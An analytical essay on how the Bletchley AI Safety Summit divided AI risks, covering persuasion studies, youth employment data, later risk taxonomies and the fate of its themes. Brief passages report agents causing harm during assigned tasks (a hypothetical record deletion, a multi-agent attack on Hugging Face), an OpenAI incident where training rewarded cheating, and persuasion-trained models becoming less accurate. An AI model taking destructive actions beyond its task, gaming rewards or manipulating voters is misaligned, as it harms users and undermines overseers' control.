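Marietje Schaake chaired the fourth roundtable, which used much stronger language about existing AI than the third. According to the UK government's summary, the societal risks of known frontier AI were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This may seem to contradict the statement in the third summary that current models posed no existential risk.

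The third and fourth summaries use "existential" in different senses. In debates about advanced AI, an existential risk usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the third summary fits that use. In the fourth, the word refers to the survival of institutions and rights. A country can lose its democracy while all its citizens survive, so one can consistently hold that current AI threatens democracy but not the human species.

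The fourth claim still needs more support than the summary gives it. Democracies sometimes end, so an existential threat to democracy is at least possible to define. Fairness and equality come in degrees, and it is hard to say what it would mean for them to stop existing. The fourth group also stated its claim about the present without hedging or citing evidence, whereas the third group hedged its claim about the future.

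Its remedies are surprisingly mild for a threat on that scale. Governments should first clarify how existing rules on matters such as privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and build on what online platforms have learned about protecting their users. This is sensible because most of the harms predate AI. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law in many countries, whether or not software made the choice. But the discrimination is often hard to prove because a rejected tenant rarely sees how the software reached its result.

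Better evaluations would help with that. The roundtable wanted tests that include "societal metrics" and examine whole workflows, not just static datasets. A static test scores a model's answers to a fixed list of questions, while a workflow test would follow what happens when, say, a careers adviser uses the model with real clients. The government's demonstration that morning of class bias in a model's advice was closer to a static test, and could not show whether an adviser would notice and correct the bias.

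Bias dropped out of the brief, and the published summary oddly mentions it only as one of the global problems that AI might help to solve, alongside the climate crisis.

Public procurement was the most practical of the proposals. A government that buys AI for its own offices can demand evidence of testing as a condition of sale, without passing a new law. Singapore has moved in this direction by trying out agents with Google in a controlled setting. Teo argued that a government has little credibility regulating agents it has not tested itself. In May 2026, Teo announced a scheme to accredit independent testers, so that buyers know whose results to trust.

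The roundtable wanted governments to involve citizens too, including young people, for instance through advisory boards. It did not say what would happen if a board advised against a system that a ministry wanted to buy. None of its remedies would slow the development of AI. It therefore asked for less than the roundtable that could not rule out a future existential threat, even though it saw one in the present.

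#### Opinion and elections

The brief named election disruption, but none of the published points deals with elections directly. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) have since randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was about four times that of typical campaign videos in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

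These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign must first get opposing voters to talk to the chatbot. If one in twenty did so and moved by four points, opposing voters would move by an average of only 0.2 points. That could matter in a very close election, and the effect would be greater if a chatbot that people already used every day favoured one side.

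Helen Margetts, who had attended the summit's first day, worked on a larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual had smaller effects. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

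The summit focused on frontier AI, but if training for persuasion matters more than model size, a persuasion campaign may not need one of the most advanced models. Safety tests that cover only those models would then miss part of the problem.

Neither study shows that AI has changed the result of an election, and an existential threat to democracy would require much more than a shift of a few points. Such experiments also do not measure a slower danger. Teo pointed out that people who know how easily AI can fake a video may stop believing genuine ones, which would weaken their trust in institutions and each other.

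#### Jobs

Jobs "barely got mentioned" at the summit, according to Schaake in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, until Sunak interviewed Elon Musk after the closing press conference and Musk predicted that AI would eliminate a great many of them. The closest reference in the summary of the fourth roundtable is the phrase "economic opportunities", in brackets, even though the discussion paper had listed labour market disruption among its societal harms.

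By 2026 economists had measured a gap in employment, mostly among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The figure compares two groups, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. A 10% fall in employment in exposed jobs and an 11% rise in the comparison group would also produce a 19% gap. The paper did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

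The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount had shown no clear drop. Employers can cut recruitment long before they dismiss anyone, so newcomers would feel the effect first.

In Canada, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline. The American and French findings are harder to explain this way because they compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, though these jobs may also differ in other ways. Together,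 the three studies make it plausible that AI has made some occupations harder to enter, but so far they give little support to Musk's prediction.

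## How well the four themes divide the risks, and which of them lasted

A good classification of risks covers every case that matters and, ideally, puts each in only one category. That is easiest if it sorts all cases by a single question, such as who or what causes the harm. The Bletchley organisers used a different question for each theme. Misuse depends on what a person intends, loss of control on how an AI system behaves, and integration into society on how widely people use AI. An unpredictable advance is a failure of foresight rather than a harm, and it leaves people less prepared for the other three. Because these questions are independent, a single event can fit several themes or none.

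### Sorting four cases

In practice, the scale of the danger separated misuse from integration into society more than intent did. The organisers restricted the misuse roundtable to "global safety", with biological and cyber risks as the examples, and gave election disruption, crime and online safety to the roundtable on integration. A fake AI video of a candidate, made to deceive voters just before an election, would therefore fall under integration, although by intent it is misuse. This division was a reasonable way to share out the work, but the names of the themes do not convey it. The UK government itself did not keep to it, and a day later wrote of "AI-enabled misuse in relation to crime" in the summit statement.

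The second case is a company that publishes an open-weight model and then learns that the model can help people make a biological weapon. This fits unpredictable advances, because the company failed to foresee an ability and the delegates discussed open models under that theme. It also fits misuse, because the harm would come from whoever used the model, and the summary of that discussion gives misuse as the main reason for concern. The company cannot recall the model, which is a loss of control in the everyday sense but not in the summit's sense, because the model may obey its users perfectly.

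Job losses are easier to place, because they fit well under integration into society. When an employer replaces its translators with AI, the system does what the employer wants, so there is no loss of control, and the change need not surprise anyone, so it doesn't depend on unpredictable advances. The classification therefore had a place for job losses, but the organisers left work out of the programme. *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023), from the research institute IFOW, noted that it "wasn't on the formal agenda".

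The hardest case to classify is an agent that causes harm while doing what somebody asked. Suppose an office tells an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes records the office needed. The office meant no harm, so this is not misuse. Somebody can switch the agent off in seconds, so it is not a loss of control. It could happen even if no other office used such an agent, so it is not a problem of integration into society either. Bletchley had no theme for accidents like this.

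The delegates came close to discussing accidents. The loss of control roundtable noted that future systems might "consider actions that their developers would not anticipate or intend", and the summit statement includes a suggestion that governments set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise". The deleted records and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 differ mainly in degree. In both cases, agents caused harm while doing an assigned task and people eventually stopped them, though it took far longer in July. With a theme for accidents, the delegates could have treated loss of control as the extreme end of a scale that starts with small, familiar failures.

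Overlaps between themes, as with the election video, do little harm at a conference, since two groups can discuss the same problem. Gaps are worse because no group is assigned to discuss a risk that fits none of the themes.

### Which risks came first

Each theme had its own roundtable, but the UK government did not rank them equally afterwards. The summit statement says participants recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". It discusses societal harms in a separate paragraph, in more cautious language. The roundtable summaries had called these harms "an existential threat" to democracy and rights, while the statement, a day later, referred to "suggestions" that they "may themselves pose an urgent threat". But it also says participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Different people probably held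 these views, but the statement attributes both to participants in general.

The summary of the sixth roundtable, on what national policymakers should do, lists the risks in a different order, as "misuse, loss of control, and wider societal harms", and leaves out unpredictable advances. The discussion paper uses the same three headings. The omission makes some sense because policymakers can punish misuse or regulate how employers use AI, but they cannot forbid unexpected advances and can only watch for them. The same roundtable did ask governments to build a deeper understanding of frontier capabilities. Only misuse and loss of control appear near the top of both lists.

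The uneven treatment of societal harms reflected a public dispute. On 30 October, more than 100 trade unions, civil society organisations and experts sent Rishi Sunak an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. The signatories thought the guest list favoured large technology companies over the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected to the focus on "remote" existential risks when algorithms were already getting people fired and lenders were profiling applicants by postcode.

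Rearranging the four themes would not have addressed the second complaint, because every theme's title restricted it to frontier AI, and a lender can profile applicants with much simpler software. The critics and the organisers therefore disagreed about which technology to discuss as well as which harms.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar case at the US embassy in London on 1 November. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity, but argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She described a pensioner who loses a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition,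 and asked whether these harms were not "existential" for the people who suffered them.

The examples make a strong moral point, but present harms are as mixed a group as future ones. The abusive partner is misusing AI, the healthcare algorithm has malfunctioned, and the facial recognition case combines a biased tool with police who trusted it. A definition of safety broad enough to cover all of these is fair to the victims, but it doesn't help a government with a small team of testers decide what to test first.

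Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, argued the day before the summit that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and helped developers evade responsibility, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. Russ Shaw of the industry network London Tech Advocates welcomed the attention to future risks because governments so often get "caught up in the here and now".

Some attendees thought the summit was broader than its critics had feared. Schaake acknowledged the worry that the government had leaned too far towards the "existential risk camp", but reported that in practice there was a lot of room to discuss discrimination and threats to democracy. This reassurance is quite limited, because Schaake had chaired the roundtable on those subjects and was less well placed to judge other discussions. Schaake also signed a statement by civil society participants, published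 in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, which called for governments to enforce existing laws first and criticised the summit for inviting too few such groups.

Margetts had expected little from the summit because of its "narrow focus" but came away thinking the day was important, mostly because of the range of governments present and the agreement on testing. Neither reason relates to the complaint about focus. Margetts also thought existential risk was worth researching, however likely people think it is.

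The summit statement's reply was that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are "not mutually exclusive". Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the sixth roundtable, likewise reported in the Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* that delegates had rejected a binary choice between current and future harms. The two are compatible, but they compete for limited budgets and staff time, so a tester who spends a month on cyberattacks has less time for discrimination.

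The civil society statement has a better argument, which is that the laws and institutions needed for today's harms are "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones. A regulator that has learned to demand evidence about hiring software will find it easier to demand evidence about a frontier model. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because testers need specialised and partly secret knowledge that they would not get from experience with hiring software.

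### Other ways to divide the risks

A few months before the summit, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also sorted risks into four groups, but consistently by cause. In malicious use, somebody intends the harm. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or countries to take risks that none of them would choose alone. Organisational risks are accidents in complex institutions, such as a company leaking a dangerous model. Rogue AIs are systems whose goals or behaviour make them hard to control.

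Malicious use corresponds closely to misuse, and rogue AIs to loss of control. The AI race and organisational risks match none of the Bletchley themes, although the discussion paper had listed competition as a factor that worsens other risks. The official programme gives no source for its division, so the similarity is not evidence that the organisers borrowed it.

Sorting risks by cause is useful because each cause suggests its own remedies. A government might restrict access to dangerous models to prevent malicious use, and require audits to prevent organisational accidents. But real events often have several causes. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 had a technical cause, because training had rewarded cheating, and an organisational one, because the company had failed to grasp the significance of an early warning. A classification by cause, though tidier than Bletchley's, would still have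 had to list the incident under both.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) deal with this by classifying every risk in two ways. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. For each one they recorded, where they could, whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. They also sorted the risks by kind of harm into seven domains with 24 subdomains, allowing a risk to belong to more than one domain. The faked election video would count as human, intentional and after release in the first scheme and as disinformation in the second, so there is no need to choose between its cause and its effect, as the Bletchley organisers had to.

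On average, the existing classifications covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains. By a generous count, the Bletchley briefs and summaries touch on about nine, from weapons and cyberattacks to privacy and overreliance, which is a respectable number for one morning's discussion. Only 7% of the classifications included risks from several AI systems interacting, and the Bletchley documents also left these out. That omission looks serious after the attack on Hugging Face, which many agents carried out together. Still, the repository measures how often people have written about a risk, not how likely or severe it is.

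The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the third comparison, uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, so the agent that deletes records now has a place alongside the more extreme cases. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

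Bengio and colleagues discuss unpredictable advances in the chapter on capabilities, not as a risk category. The same chapter gives four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most or all mental work. This placement is more accurate, because limits on foresight affect every risk. The table shows how the four cases are classified under the causes that Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish, the domains of Slattery and colleagues, and the categories of the 2026 report.

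| Case | Bletchley theme | Cause | Domain of harm | Category in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked election video | Integration | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious use |
| Dangerous open-weight release | Unpredictable advances | Malicious use | Misuse, or AI system safety | None (a matter of risk management) |
| Job losses | Integration, but not on the agenda | AI race | Socioeconomic harm | Systemic risks |
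| Agent that deletes needed records | None | Rogue AIs, if the harm were catastrophic | AI system safety | Malfunctions |

The open-weight release is hard to place in any of these schemes. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a very similar example under malicious use because of what others might do with the model, even though a company that publishes one in good faith has no malicious intent. The 2026 report covers open-weight models under risk management. This seems right, since publishing a model is a decision that changes the size of several risks, much as a leap in capability does.

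### What lasted

The 2026 report has the best-documented link to Bletchley, where governments agreed to support the series. The first full edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and largely left those four subjects to other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. They cited the Bletchley Declaration to support this focus.

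The Declaration did not contain the four themes. The scientists took from it the older arrangement, in which misuse and control come first and other forums handle most societal harms. They dropped bias but did not abandon integration altogether, since they kept a section on jobs, which the roundtables had neglected. Schaake and Margetts were both senior advisers to the report.

Later summits moved in another direction. In November 2023 the UK government expected South Korea and France to host further "AI Safety Summits", but France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and called fair access to computing power and data essential. The fourth Bletchley theme had included global inequality, but nothing in the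 foreword traces his concern to that roundtable, and countries with little computing power had their own reasons to raise the issue.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched at the time of the summit, began with a remit close to the theme of unpredictable advances. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" when AI improved quickly or in ways nobody had foreseen, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, because the same government had written the programme for the roundtables two weeks earlier, though the mission does not refer to the theme. The institute was also to study societal harms, and the summit statement says its work would range from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

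On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the range of work described in the summit statement, though it may be true of most of the institute's work. The UK government (2025) called the change a "reset", while Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

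The renamed institute's new remit included only part of the fourth theme, integration into society. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks it covered. At Bletchley, crime and online safety had come under integration. The government now divided the risks by intent, as the word "misuse" had always implied. The institute kept the parts of the integration theme that involve deliberate harm and dropped bias, which is usually unintended.

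Loss of control also remained a government concern. In a written statement to the UK Parliament that month, the government cited the first International AI Safety Report as warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not just from malicious users. A report that began at Bletchley thus helped to justify keeping one of the summit's themes. The AI Security Institute (AISI), now part of the Cabinet Office, no longer mentions surprise in its short mission statement. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI also still studies social questions. In June 2026, it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

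AI companies have kept to an even shorter list of risks. After the Seoul summit of 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, chosen from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Almost all of these risks fall under misuse or loss of control. Manipulation could affect society more widely, but companies do not usually monitor bias or effects on jobs.

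One reason may be how companies choose which risks to include. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it meets tests such as being severe, measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of jobs, or a small bias repeated across millions of decisions, would probably fail the last test. The choice has some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The frameworks came out of the summits, since companies had published earlier safety policies for Bletchley and the Seoul meeting followed from it. Their categories may not have, because a company worried about lawsuits and disasters could have arrived at much the same list without the summits.

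The theme of unpredictable advances has fared worst. Stelling and colleagues found that no company commits to a process for identifying new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. All twelve frameworks therefore depend on someone having already thought of the danger. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, do mention that attempts to break their models might reveal unfamiliar dangers, and the chipmaker Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks".
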